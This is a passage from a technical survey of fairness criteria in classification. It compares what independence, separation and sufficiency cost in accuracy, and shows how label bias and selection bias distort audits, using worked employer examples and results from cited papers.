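| Difference in selection rate | 0.28 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.05 | 0.25 → 0.05 |
| Difference in TPR | 0.27 → 0.03 | 0.14 → 0.05 | 0.24 → 0.05 |
| Difference in FPR | 0.19 → 0.05 | 0.08 → 0.02 | 0.09 → 0.03 |
| Difference in PPV | 0.07 → 0.07 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.23 → 0.07 |
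| Difference in FOR (unconstrained) | 0.03 → 0.15 | 0.06 → 0.14 | 0.08 → 0.23 |

Two of the PPV differences are slightly above 0.05 on average, but Jiang and Dobriban count them as successes because they lie within two standard deviations of the target. Even an adjustment that used the test labels reached only 62%, 75% and 69% accuracy, so a better search would not have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

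Most of the accuracy loss on COMPAS seems to come from bringing the PPVs closer together. For comparison, Jiang and Dobriban ran a method that constrained only the selection rates. Its accuracy was 67%, one point below the original model, and its selection rates differed by 0.06 between groups. The groups' TPRs and FPRs also differed by no more than 0.04, although the method didn't constrain them, but their PPVs differed by 0.15. The other six points of accuracy were lost in reducing that difference.

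The widening difference in false omission rates is no accident either. If two groups have the same selection rate and the same PPV, the formula p = PPV · SR + FOR · (1 − SR) gives

FOR_a − FOR_b = (p_a − p_b) / (1 − SR).

The false omission rates must then differ by more than the base rates do.

In a second experiment, Jiang and Dobriban also constrained the false omission rates. They had often found no solution at a tolerance of 0.05, so they raised it to 0.10 and dropped the requirements on selection rates and FPRs. The remaining constraints were equal opportunity and both parts of sufficiency. Accuracy on COMPAS fell from 68% to 65%. For the two sexes in ACSIncome, the best achievable accuracy stayed at 79%. With five racial groups, it fell from 78% to 57%, and the largest difference in FPR grew from 0.09 to 0.57. Even then, the method had to widen the tolerances slightly in two thirds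 of the runs.

These classifiers make some decisions at random, so two people in the same group with identical records can get different outcomes. In the first experiment, Jiang and Dobriban's method randomly overrode between 2% and 6% of decisions, in addition to any changes from moving the thresholds. Jiang and Dobriban do not resolve whether a designer could confine the randomness to some part of the population.

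### Calibrated scores and a single error rate

Tolerances work differently for calibrated scores. Matsui Smola and Smola show that for independence and calibration, the difference between the groups' average scores and the difference between their errors (average score minus base rate) must add up to at least the base-rate gap. Making the score less informative doesn't help, because the condition doesn't depend on signal. If the base-rate gap is 0.2 and the average scores are within 0.05 of each other, the errors must differ by at least 0.15.

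The larger the gap between the two groups' base rates, the more accurate a score must be to come close to satisfying both separation and calibration. If a score is perfectly calibrated, and the average scores of the two groups' positives differ by at most 0.05, as do those of their negatives, then the average distance between a person's score and label is at most 0.05 divided by the gap. That limit is 0.25 for a gap of 0.2 and 0.125 for a gap of 0.4. Both are demanding, since giving everyone in group a a score of 0.5 would produce an average distance of 0.5. A gap of 0.05 imposes no limit, because the bound is then 1, the largest distance possible.

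When prediction is imperfect and base rates differ between groups, a calibrated score can't fully satisfy separation. In *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues studied how much of separation can remain. They define a score's false positive error as the average score among negatives, and its false negative error as the average shortfall from 1 among positives. In a calibrated score, the ratio between these two errors depends only on the base rate, so if one error is equal across groups, the other must differ. They prove that calibration is compatible with equalizing either error, or one weighted sum of the two, across groups. Adding a second, different equality forces perfect prediction.

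To match the chosen error, their algorithm worsens the predictions for the group with the lower error. It picks members at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. Suppose the employer's score is calibrated, with an average of 0.80 among group a's positives and 0.72 among group b's. The false negative errors are then 0.20 and 0.28. To equalize them, the algorithm would give group a's base rate, 0.5, to a random 27% of its members. The score stays calibrated because, on average, half of a random sample from group a is positive. But calibration also determines the false positive errors, which start at 0.20 for group a and 0.12 for group b. Group a's false positive error rises to 0.28, so the difference between the groups doubles from 0.08 to 0.16.

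Pleiss and colleagues raise two objections to their own solution. It achieves equality only by making predictions worse for one group, without helping the other. It also places the burden on people chosen at random, who may lose a job or stay in jail because the program discarded information about them. Another algorithm might spread the burden differently, but if the original scores are as good as the data allow, no other calibrated solution makes fewer errors.

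The algorithm also fails when one group's predictions are too poor, because it can't make the other group's predictions worse than giving everyone the base rate, the least informative calibrated score. Pleiss and colleagues ran into this limit on COMPAS, where matching the false positive error for Black defendants would have required a score for white defendants worse than their base rate. On the Adult data, they could equalize the false negative errors of men and women, but the difference in false positive errors grew. The algorithm did little harm only on a dataset of heart patients, where the weighted errors of middle-aged and older adults were almost equal to begin with. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that the most useful step for COMPAS would be to improve predictions for the group with the higher error by collecting more data or better features.

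### How much a tolerance helps at a given gap

A tolerance often removes most of the conflict between independence and separation. The total violation must be at least the gap times the signal, and in the tests by Matsui Smola and Smola this was no more than about 0.13 at exact separation. With a tolerance of 0.05 on each criterion, the bound caps the signal at 0.50 on Adult, below the 0.63 that exact separation alone permits. On COMPAS the cap is 0.76, about twice the signal any threshold achieved, and on the ACS data there is no cap. The bound only rules combinations out, so a classifier below the cap may still be unachievable. But on COMPAS the comparison method came close to both criteria and lost one point of accuracy, which suggests that the two hardly conflict there.

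Sufficiency is harder to approximate. A model can come close to both independence and calibration only if the base-rate gap between groups is small. It can come close to both separation and calibration only if that gap is small or its predictions are very good. Equal PPVs alone are achievable, as Jiang and Dobriban's results show, but the groups' false omission rates then diverge.

The number of groups also matters, because a tolerance has to hold for every pair of groups, so the pair with the widest gap sets the limit. This may partly explain why the same tolerances lowered accuracy by four points for two sexes and by ten for five racial groups.

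Bargh and colleagues recommend examining base rates before enforcing independence. An auditor can use the bound to do this quickly, by multiplying the gap in base rates by the classifier's TPR − FPR and comparing the product with the sum of the two tolerances. If the product is larger, no adjustment can meet both criteria without lowering TPR − FPR. In the employer's case the product is 0.12, so tolerances of 0.05 each are too tight and tolerances of 0.06 each are just wide enough.

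## What each criterion costs in accuracy

The accuracy lost by meeting a criterion is the difference in accuracy between the most accurate classifier and the most accurate one that meets the criterion. This difference has a clear meaning only if the labels are correct, because some right decisions would count as mistakes under biased labels.

We can use a second employer to compare how much each criterion reduces accuracy. It has 1,000 people in each group and the same base rates as before, 0.5 and 0.3. Its application files yield a calibrated score with four possible values, and nothing else in the files helps predict the label.

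| Score | People in group a | People in group b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 150 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 600 |

Selecting a person with score r is correct with probability r, and rejecting them is correct with probability 1 − r. The most accurate rule therefore selects everyone with a score above 1/2, which here means the people with scores of 0.9 or 0.6. This rule gets 1,590 of the 2,000 decisions right on average, an accuracy of 79.5%, but it fails every criterion. Selection rates are 50% in group a and 25% in group b, TPRs are 0.78 and 0.60, PPVs are 0.78 and 0.72, and false omission rates are 0.22 and 0.16.

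### One threshold for each group

Suppose the employer must select 400 people from each group. Within a group, replacing a selected person with a rejected one who has a higher score keeps the selection rate the same and raises the expected number of correct decisions. The most accurate rule therefore selects the 400 highest scorers in each group, which usually means a different threshold for each group.

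Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) prove in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that the best rule has this form under independence and also under equal false positive rates. The argument for equal false positive rates takes one more step. Replacing low-scoring selected people with high-scoring rejected ones reduces false positives, so the rule can select more high scorers before the false positive rate returns to its old level.

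The size of the shift follows from putting a price λ on disparity. Write r for a person's probability of a positive label and π_a and π_b for the groups' shares of the population. Selecting a further share of group a with probability r changes the overall error by π_a(1 − 2r) per unit, and raises the difference in selection rates, SR_a − SR_b, by one unit. The change is worthwhile if π_a(1 − 2r) + λ is negative. Solving for r, and doing the same for group b, gives the rule for independence:

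select in group a if r > 1/2 + λ/(2π_a)

select in group b if r > 1/2 − λ/(2π_b).

If the groups differ in size, the smaller group's threshold moves further. For equal opportunity, selecting the same further share of group a raises the TPR by r/p_a, so the thresholds become

group a: r > 1 / [2 − λ/(π_a p_a)]

group b: r > 1 / [2 + λ/(π_b p_b)].

These are special cases of a result in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024). The result also covers unequal weights on false positives and false negatives, which move the starting point away from 1/2.

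All of these rules need to know each person's group. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derive the best rule for a classifier that sees only the other features x. Under independence it selects a person if

r(x) − 1/2 > λ · [P(A = a | x) − k],

where k is a constant. The more strongly the features suggest that someone belongs to group a, the higher the threshold that person faces. An engineer can build this rule from two ordinary models, one predicting the label and one predicting the group, and can then adjust λ without retraining either. On a German credit dataset, with age above or below 25 as the sensitive attribute, this simple method generally matched a more elaborate one and made fewer errors at the strictest fairness levels. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the result to several sensitive attributes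 at once, and again the best classifier shifts the threshold from person to person.

A drawback of group-specific thresholds is that two people with the same probability of doing the job well can get different decisions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a single threshold satisfies another important idea of equality, because it holds everyone to the same standard.

### Independence

The second employer has to close a difference of 250 people between the groups. It loses the least accuracy by rejecting people in group a who have a score of 0.6 and selecting people in group b who have a score of 0.4. Each change replaces a decision that is right 60% of the time with one that is right 40% of the time, which loses 0.2 correct decisions on average. The 250 changes therefore lose 50 correct decisions, and accuracy falls from 79.5% to 77.0%. The employer could, for example, select 400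 people from each group by rejecting a random half of group a's 0.6s and accepting all of group b's 0.4s. Each percentage point of disparity removed lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, which corresponds to λ = 0.1 in the formula above.

Better predictions would not make independence free. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a classifier meets independence, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the base-rate gap. The proof is short. In any group, the number of people selected can differ from the number of positives only through mistakes, so the group's error rate is at least |SR − p|. Under independence both groups have the same SR, and therefore

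error_a + error_b ≥ |SR − p_a| + |SR − p_b| ≥ |p_a − p_b|.

With a gap of 0.2, even an employer who could foresee everyone's performance would have to make the wrong decision for 10% of people on average to select both groups at the same rate. If it selected 40% of each group, it would turn away 100 good workers from group a and hire 100 bad ones from group b. At least one group must have an error rate of half the gap or more.

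This bound does not depend on group sizes, and Zhao and Gordon warn that overall accuracy can hide the loss of accuracy within a group. If group b made up a tenth of the population and an employer with perfect foresight selected 50% of each group, it would make no mistakes in group a and misjudge 20% of group b, but its overall error rate would be only 2%.

Allowing selection rates to differ between groups lowers the minimum error. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) shows that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the gap in base rates minus the difference in selection rates. If the base rates differ by 0.20, allowing selection rates to differ by 0.05 lowers this minimum from 0.20 to 0.15.

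The bound is a minimum for the total error, though, and is a poor guide to how much error independence adds. The second employer's error rates add up to 41% without any constraint and 46% when it selects 400 from each group, both far above the 20% minimum. Independence lowers accuracy by 2.5 points rather than 10 because the decisions that change were already uncertain.

Menon and Williamson turn this into a general formula. Each decision that the constraint changes lowers expected accuracy by |2r − 1|, where r is the person's probability of a positive label. This loss is 0 for someone with an even chance of a positive label and 1 for someone whose label is certain. The total loss depends on how many decisions change and how certain those people's labels are. No accuracy is lost if the best unconstrained classifier already selects the groups at similar enough rates. Menon and Williamson also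 prove that each further reduction in the permitted difference lowers accuracy by at least as much as the previous reduction of the same size, so removing half of a disparity lowers accuracy by at most half as much as removing all of it.

They describe the underlying cause as the alignment between label and group, meaning how far the features that predict one also predict the other. In their example, each person has a single feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The label is positive when x is above 0, and the person belongs to the favoured group when x is above some value t. At t = 0, label and group coincide. As t rises, they overlap less, and disparity can be reduced further without losing accuracy. Because x fully determines the label, each changed decision lowers accuracy by the same amount, and the trade-off is a straight line. If a higher x only makes a positive label more likely,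 the trade-off is a curve, because the employer can first change the uncertain decisions, which reduce accuracy less.

Roh and colleagues express alignment as a correlation, measured by P(Y=1 | A=a) + P(Y=0 | A=b), which equals 1 plus the base-rate gap. With fixed marginals, a higher label-group correlation therefore worsens the trade-off between accuracy and independence. Their simulated classifiers show the same pattern when independence is the only fairness criterion.

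This holds other things being equal, but it can fail in either direction depending on how informative the features are. Suppose both base rates are 30%, but the features identify every positive in group a and carry no information in group b. The most accurate classifier then selects 30% of group a and nobody from group b, so meeting independence lowers accuracy even though the correlation is zero. If the base rates are instead 45% and 25% and the features carry no information in either group, the most accurate classifier rejects everyone and so meets independence with no loss of accuracy, despite the correlation.

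Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, which can understate how much a constraint harms people. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) considers screening for diabetes, where a test is worthwhile if the patient's risk is above 1.5%. Screening everyone above that threshold would test about 85% of people, but the rate would differ across racial and ethnic groups. Equal rates would mean screening the riskiest 85% of each group. Some patients in low-risk groups would then get tests they don't need, and some in high-risk groups would miss tests they do. Members of every group would be worse off than under the single threshold.

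### Separation and equal opportunity

A perfect predictor satisfies separation however much the base rates differ between groups, so separation does not impose the minimum error that independence does. Zhao and colleagues derive this from their own bound, which subtracts the difference in selection rates from the difference in base rates. Under separation, the first difference can be as large as the second, which makes the bound zero. Any loss of accuracy under separation must therefore come from imperfect prediction.

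Hardt and colleagues find the best classifier under separation with a graph. An ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots a score's TPR against its FPR at every threshold. For the second employer, the curves pass through these points:

| Lowest score selected | Group a: FPR, TPR | Group b: FPR, TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.06, 0.54 | 0.01, 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.22, 0.78 | 0.10, 0.60 |
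| 0.4 | 0.46, 0.94 | 0.23, 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The construction has three steps.

1. Draw both groups' curves on one graph. A group can reach any point on its own curve with a threshold, and any point between the curve and the diagonal by randomizing between thresholds.
2. Separation requires both groups to be at the same point, so keep only the area that lies under both curves. Its upper edge follows whichever curve is lower.
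3. Choose the point on that edge with the fewest expected errors, and give each group the threshold, or random mixture of two thresholds, that reaches it.

For the second employer, one best point is an FPR of 0.10 and a TPR of 0.60. Group b is already at this point. Group a reaches it if the employer selects everyone in the group who scores 0.9 and a random quarter of those who score 0.6. This reverses 150 decisions. Each reversal loses 0.2 correct decisions on average, so accuracy falls to 78.0%.

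Equal opportunity reduces accuracy less because the two groups need only the same TPR, not the same point on the graph. The employer can keep group a's selections unchanged and select 135 of group b's 150 people with a score of 0.4, which raises group b's TPR from 0.60 to 0.78. Accuracy is then 78.15%. If scores vary continuously, equal opportunity never needs randomization, because each group's curve reaches every TPR.

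Hardt and colleagues applied the method to 301,536 credit scores from 2003, with four racial groups and a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay. They measured profit rather than accuracy. As a share of the profit the lender could make with no constraint, the results were:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
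| Separation | 80.2% |
| Independence | 69.8% |

Separation cost more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted repayment best for white borrowers. Under separation, a lender has to treat every group as if its repayment were as hard to predict as the hardest group's. As a result, the lender rejects more white applicants who would have repaid, and good applicants from the other groups also find it slightly harder to borrow. Under equal opportunity, the lender can still use its better information about white applicants.

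Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in making the lender bear this loss, because the lender can pay for better data. Without a separation requirement, a lender that maximizes profit may not find it worthwhile to improve predictions for a small group, whose creditworthy members then go without loans. If separation is mandatory, poor predictions for any group reduce the lender's own profit. Hardt and colleagues also prove that training a score first and adjusting the thresholds afterwards loses little, provided the score's distribution among the positives and negatives of each group is close to that of the best possible score.

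Separation would reduce accuracy even if the two groups had identical ROC curves and differed only in their base rates. The second employer's curves meet at the chosen point, so group a can match group b there exactly, but separation still lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. This is because a threshold of 1/2 requires stronger evidence in group b. In group a, where half the people are positive, an applicant reaches a probability of 0.5 with a file that is equally common among good and bad workers. In group b, where the odds start at 3 to 7, the file has to be 2.3 times as common among good workers as among bad ones. The most accurate rule is therefore stricter in group b, which lowers both its TPR and its FPR.

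In experiments by Roh and colleagues, a higher correlation also worsened the trade-off between accuracy and separation. It would not do so for a perfect classifier, but real classifiers make errors, and the base-rate gap moves their most accurate decisions to different points on the two groups' ROC curves. This helps to explain the result.

### Sufficiency

When a model outputs a score, training it for accuracy also tends to bring it closer to sufficiency. Suppose a model gives some members of group b a score of 0.7, but only 60% of them are positive. Lowering their score to 0.6 would reduce their average squared error by 0.01, the square of the miscalibration. A learning method that minimizes squared error and can tell the groups apart therefore tends to remove such discrepancies. Hardt and colleagues conclude that sufficiency shows that a score makes full use of group membership for prediction,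 not that it protects anyone against discrimination.

The loss in accuracy arises when the employer turns scores into decisions, because a single threshold on calibrated scores can give the groups different PPVs. For the second employer, the PPVs are 0.78 and 0.72.

Benger and Ligett work out which decisions can satisfy sufficiency, given calibrated scores with a finite number of values. For each group they map every pair of PPV and FOR that some rule can achieve, which they call the feasible region. At a given selection rate, choosing people from the top score down gives the highest possible PPV and the lowest possible FOR. These best pairs form the edge of the region:

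| Lowest score selected | Group a: selection rate, PPV, FOR | Group b: selection rate, PPV, FOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.30, 0.90, 0.33 | 0.10, 0.90, 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 0.50, 0.78, 0.22 | 0.25, 0.72, 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.70, 0.67, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.60, 0.10 |

The employer can also reach worse pairs by replacing some of its choices with random ones at the same selection rate, which moves both PPV and FOR towards the group's base rate. The region therefore contains every pair between the edge and the point where PPV and FOR both equal the base rate.

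Sufficiency requires a (PPV, FOR) pair that lies in both groups' regions. The shared PPV must be above both base rates and no higher than the top score in either group. The shared FOR must be below both base rates and no lower than the bottom score in either group. For instance, if nobody in group b had a score above 0.5, the regions would not overlap, because no selection from group b could have a PPV above 0.5, while any informative selection from group a would.

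An overlap does not guarantee a sensible classifier, because some shared pairs come from selecting almost everyone in group a and almost nobody in group b. Benger and Ligett note the extreme case, in which the person's group determines the decision. This formally satisfies sufficiency because all selected people are in one group and all rejected people are in the other, so the groups cannot be compared among people who received the same decision.

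For any overall selection rate, the most accurate classifier has the highest shared PPV, so it lies on the edge of the overlap. Benger and Ligett's algorithm searches that edge for the most accurate point. The second employer can reach at most 78.0% accuracy, for example by selecting all the 0.9s and 0.6s, a random two thirds of group a's 0.4s and a random ninth of group b's. Both groups then have a PPV of 0.70 and an FOR of about 0.15. But the gap between their selection rates widens, because group a's rate rises from 50% to 63%, whereas independence lowered it, and group b's rises only from 25% to 27%.

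Benger and Ligett tested the algorithm on credit scores, COMPAS and California income data. Before the adjustment, each pair of values refers to the two groups in the order given.

| | FICO credit scores, white and Black | COMPAS, white and Black | ACS Income, men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.8819 → 0.8676 | 0.6629 → 0.6563 | 0.8190 → 0.8167 |
| PPV before | 0.91, 0.79 | 0.66, 0.68 | 0.80, 0.76 |
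| PPV after | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| FOR before | 0.20, 0.13 | 0.33, 0.36 | 0.17, 0.14 |
| FOR after | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The losses are between 0.2 and 1.4 percentage points, and the largest is on the credit scores, where the predictive values differed most to begin with. The income data are the most realistic test, because Benger and Ligett had to train and calibrate a model and apply it to new people. Averaged over 100 random splits, the remaining differences were about 0.005 in PPV and 0.004 in FOR. The COMPAS result is more of an illustration, because no official calibrated scores exist. Benger and Ligett instead gave each COMPAS score the reoffending rate of everyone who received it, and assumed that this rate held in both groups.

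Overall accuracy can fall only slightly while the results for one group change a lot. In the credit score data, PPV is the share of approved applicants who repay. To raise it from 0.79 to 0.91 for Black applicants, a lender would have to approve fewer of them, and the share of creditworthy people among those it rejected would rise from 13% to 23%. No threshold gives the same two values for white applicants, so the lender would have to make some decisions about them less accurate on purpose, for example by making some at random.

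The method tolerates modest errors in calibration. If every score is within ε of the true share of positives in each group, the groups' PPVs differ by at most 2ε, and so do their FORs. Having more than two groups is a bigger obstacle, because all the regions must share a point.

### Estimating the best possible trade-off

When a fairness constraint lowers accuracy, a developer can't tell from the drop alone whether it is unavoidable or due to a poor training method. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the unavoidable loss for independence and equal opportunity without training a fair classifier. The estimate uses only each person's group and a soft label, which is the probability that the person is positive.

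1. Split the people at random into two sets.
2. On the first set, estimate the groups' shares of the population and, for equal opportunity, the share of people who are both positive and in each group.
3. Pick a value of λ and compute the two thresholds from the formulas given earlier.
4. On the second set, apply the thresholds and calculate the expected error and disparity from the soft labels. A selected person with soft label c counts as an error of 1 − c, and a rejected one as an error of c.
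5. Repeat with other values of λ, each time halving the range that can still contain the value for zero disparity. The results trace out the best possible trade-off.

For a fixed λ, the estimates converge on the true values as the dataset grows. Stricter fairness requires more data because a larger λ magnifies any error in the estimated group sizes. The amount of data required also rises steeply as a group gets smaller.

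Sharma and colleagues compared their curve with four existing methods on synthetic data, on images that many people had labelled, and on the Adult income data. Averaged over five runs, the curve showed lower error at a given disparity than the classifiers from three of the methods, which is expected because the curve is a lower limit on error. The fourth method, which handles only independence, often gave an even lower curve. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the method computing a different, looser bound that may be impossible for any classifier to reach.

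The accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of the soft labels. For Adult, they came from a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, so the curve shows the best trade-off available with that model's probabilities. A better model or better features could achieve a better trade-off. The method also does not yet cover full separation or sufficiency.

The main influences on cost differ by criterion. The last column refers to the second employer, whose best accuracy without a constraint is 79.5%.

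| Criterion | Lowest possible error with perfect prediction | What raises the cost when prediction is imperfect | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | The base-rate gap times the smaller group's share of the population | A large difference in selection rates before the constraint, and confident predictions about the people whose decisions change | 77.0% |
| Equal opportunity | Zero | A large difference in TPR before the constraint, from unequal base rates or unequal predictability | 78.15% |
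| Separation | Zero | One group being harder to predict, and a base-rate gap that puts the best decisions at different points on the ROC curves | 78.0% |
| Sufficiency | Zero | Large differences in PPV and FOR after thresholding, and too few high scores in the group with the lower base rate or low scores in the other | 78.0% |

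## How wrong labels and selective sampling change measured fairness

The comparisons so far treated the recorded labels as correct and the recorded people as representative. If either assumption is false, an auditor working from the records will get some rates right and others wrong. How the bias entered the data determines which rates are wrong.

### Two models of bias

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, start from an unbiased distribution that nobody can observe and define two random processes that distort it.

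Under label bias, everyone stays in the dataset but some labels flip. The chance of a flip depends only on a person's group and true label. In a given group, let ε₁ be the chance that a true positive goes on record as a negative, and ε₀ the chance that a true negative goes on record as a positive. If r is the true probability that someone with certain features is positive, the probability of a positive record is

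r̃ = (1 − ε₁) · r + ε₀ · (1 − r) = ε₀ + (1 − ε₁ − ε₀) · r.

This is a linear function of r, and averaging it over the group gives the same equation for the base rate. When supervisors wrongly record 40% of group b's good workers as poor and make no other mistakes, ε₁ is 0.4 and ε₀ is 0. A true base rate of 50% is then recorded as 30%, and an applicant with a 90% chance of doing well has a 54% chance of a good record.

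Under selection bias, the labels are right, but people enter the dataset at rates that depend on their group and label. Let δ be the rate at which a group's positives enter, divided by the rate at which its negatives enter. Bayes' theorem then gives

r̃ / (1 − r̃) = δ · r / (1 − r),

so selection multiplies everyone's odds of a positive label by the same constant. It does the same to the odds for the whole group. If all of b's negatives enter the data but only three in seven of its positives do, δ is 3/7. The group's odds go from 1:1 to 3:7, which is again a base rate of 30%. The applicant with a 90% chance goes from odds of 9:1 to 27:7, or 79%.

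The two processes differ most for people whose label is nearly certain. Someone in group b who is sure to do well has only a 60% chance of a positive label under label bias, but always has a positive label under selection bias if they enter the data.

Wrong labels and selective sampling can affect the same data. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) models a case in which some members of the disadvantaged group first drop out of the data at rates that depend on their true label. Biased labellers then mark a share of the remaining positives as negative.

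### Both processes preserve the ranking within a group

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, noticed that all of these models change probabilities by a formula of one type, a linear fractional transformation:

r̃ = (P · r + Q) / (R · r + S).

For label flips, P = 1 − ε₁ − ε₀, Q = ε₀, R = 0 and S = 1. For selection, P = δ, Q = 0, R = δ − 1 and S = 1. Such a transformation keeps people in the same order if PS − QR is positive and the denominator stays positive. PS − QR equals 1 − ε₁ − ε₀ for flips and δ for selection. Flips therefore preserve the order within a group unless the two flip rates add up to 1 or more, and selection preserves it unless none of the group's positives enter the data.

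A threshold on the biased probability is thus also a threshold on the true one, but the level can differ. If the employer selects everyone whose biased probability of doing well is above 0.5, members of group a need a true probability above 0.5. Members of group b need more than 0.83 under the label bias described above, and more than 0.70 under the selection bias. The biased probabilities can also rank applicants from different groups in the wrong order. Under the label bias, an applicant from b with a true probability of 0.8 ranks below an applicant from a with 0.5.

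Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, prove that underestimating group b in this way raises b's threshold, leaves a's unchanged, and lowers the employer's payoff. They add that an employer has little reason to pay for better data on b if b is small, because the errors don't affect its decisions about anyone else.

### A perfect classifier on biased records

The effect of each bias on an audit is easiest to see with a classifier that makes no mistakes. Half of each group does the job well, and the classifier perfectly predicts who does. On unbiased data, it would meet independence, separation and sufficiency because the groups have equal base rates.

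In the label-bias case, group b has 1,000 people, and supervisors wrongly rate 200 of its 500 good workers as bad. In the selection-bias case, group b has 1,400 people, and the data include all 700 who would do badly but only 300 of the 700 who would do well.

| | Group a | Group b, label bias | Group b, selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded positive, selected | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Recorded positive, rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 |
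| Recorded negative, selected | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Recorded negative, rejected | 500 | 500 | 700 |
| Recorded base rate | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| TPR | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FPR | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| PPV | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| FOR | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The recorded base-rate gap is 0.2 in both cases, but the audit results differ greatly. Under label bias, the classifier passes independence and equal opportunity. It fails separation because 200 of b's 700 recorded negatives are good workers whom it correctly selected. These 200 people also lower b's PPV to 0.60, so the classifier fails predictive parity too.

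Under selection bias, separation and sufficiency hold in the sample. Independence appears to fail because the classifier selects 50% of one sampled group and 30% of the other, although it would select half of each group in the full population.

Sufficiency holds here only because the classifier is perfect. The first employer's classifier had equal error rates in both groups but a lower PPV and FOR in group b. Selection bias alone could produce these differences. If the true base rates were equal and only three in seven of group b's positives had entered the data, the classifier would meet all three criteria in the full population and still produce exactly the recorded rates.

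### Which measurements keep their true value

TPR is computed only over a group's positives, and FPR only over its negatives. If selection depends only on group and label, the dataset contains a random sample of each. There may be too few positives, but the classifier accepts the same share of them on average, and the same holds for negatives, so both rates keep their true values on average. Blum and Stangl use this fact when they observe that, in their setting, the best classifier for the unbiased distribution still satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds on under-represented data.

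Label flips mix the two kinds of people. Sharma and Deshpande show that each measured rate is a weighted average of the true ones:

measured TPR = q · TPR + (1 − q) · FPR

measured FPR = s · FPR + (1 − s) · TPR,

where q is the share of recorded positives who are truly positive and s is the share of recorded negatives who are truly negative. If supervisors only ever mark good workers down, every recorded positive is genuine. Then q is 1 and the measured TPR is correct. In group b, s is 500/700, so a classifier with a true TPR of 0.80 and a true FPR of 0.20 has a measured FPR of 0.37.

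PPV and FOR are the shares of positives among predicted positives and predicted negatives, so each bias changes them by the same formula as it changes the base rate. In the example, the label bias multiplies both by 0.6, and the selection bias multiplies their odds by 3/7.

Label flips leave the selection rate alone, but selection bias distorts it by changing the mix of positives and negatives in the sample.

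| Criterion and the rates behind it | Some positives recorded as negative | Some negatives recorded as positive | Selection by group and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence (selection rate) | Correct | Correct | Distorted |
| Equal opportunity (TPR) | Correct | Distorted | Correct |
| Separation (TPR and FPR) | FPR distorted | TPR distorted | Correct |
| Sufficiency (PPV and FOR) | Distorted | Distorted | Distorted |

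The table assumes that the bias depends only on group and true label, and it has a few exceptions, such as the perfect classifier's PPV under selection. Equal opportunity is the only criterion that stays correct both when positives are recorded as negatives and when they are missing. Sharma and Deshpande prove that it also stays correct when both happen together, as in Blum and Stangl's model. Their remark that the result extends easily to independence is true of label flips but not of selection, as the perfect classifier's selection rates of 50% and 30% show.

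Liao and Naghizadeh reach a matching result for employers who impose a fairness criterion on data in which some truly positive members of group b are labeled negative. An employer who imposes independence or equal opportunity still meets that criterion on the true labels, but one who imposes equal false positive rates or full separation does not.

A distorted rate doesn't always change whether a criterion appears to be met, because a criterion only compares groups. If both groups have the same flip rates, or the same δ, the same formula applies to both PPVs, so equal PPVs stay equal. Equal flip rates are not enough for separation, because the weights q and s also depend on the base rate. When base rates differ, a classifier with equal true error rates can show unequal measured ones. Selection that doesn't depend on the label doesn't distort the rates within a group. In simulations in *On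 the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, random undersampling changed neither the fairness measures nor the overall performance, except in degenerate cases.

Favier and colleagues prove that when selection hides some of one group's positives and leaves the other group alone, even correct probabilities look unfair when tested for independence in the sample, unless the features carry no information about the label. Suppose half of group b has a true probability of 0.8 and the other half has 0.2, so the average is 0.5. If selection removes four in seven of the group's positives, people with the lower probability make up 62% of the group's remaining sample, and the average true probability falls to 0.43. A model that gave everyone the right probability would then seem to disadvantage group b. Using independence as a training constraint to push this measured disparity to zero would move the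 model away from the correct probabilities.

### When the bias depends on more than group and label

Favier and colleagues call their assumption a simplification that makes the mathematics possible. Supervisors might instead mark down only those good workers in group b who went to certain schools. A classifier trained on the records could learn this pattern and reject the same 200 people. This bias would hide real unfairness, whereas the bias in the earlier examples produced false signs of it. Measured against the recorded labels, the classifier would look perfect in both groups, with a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, but against the true labels, b's TPR would be 0.60.

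A measured gap can shrink while the true one grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports this for models that outline objects in images. On a dataset of faces, raising label corruption from 50% to 75% reduced the measured gap in accuracy between subgroups from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points, while the gap measured against clean labels rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

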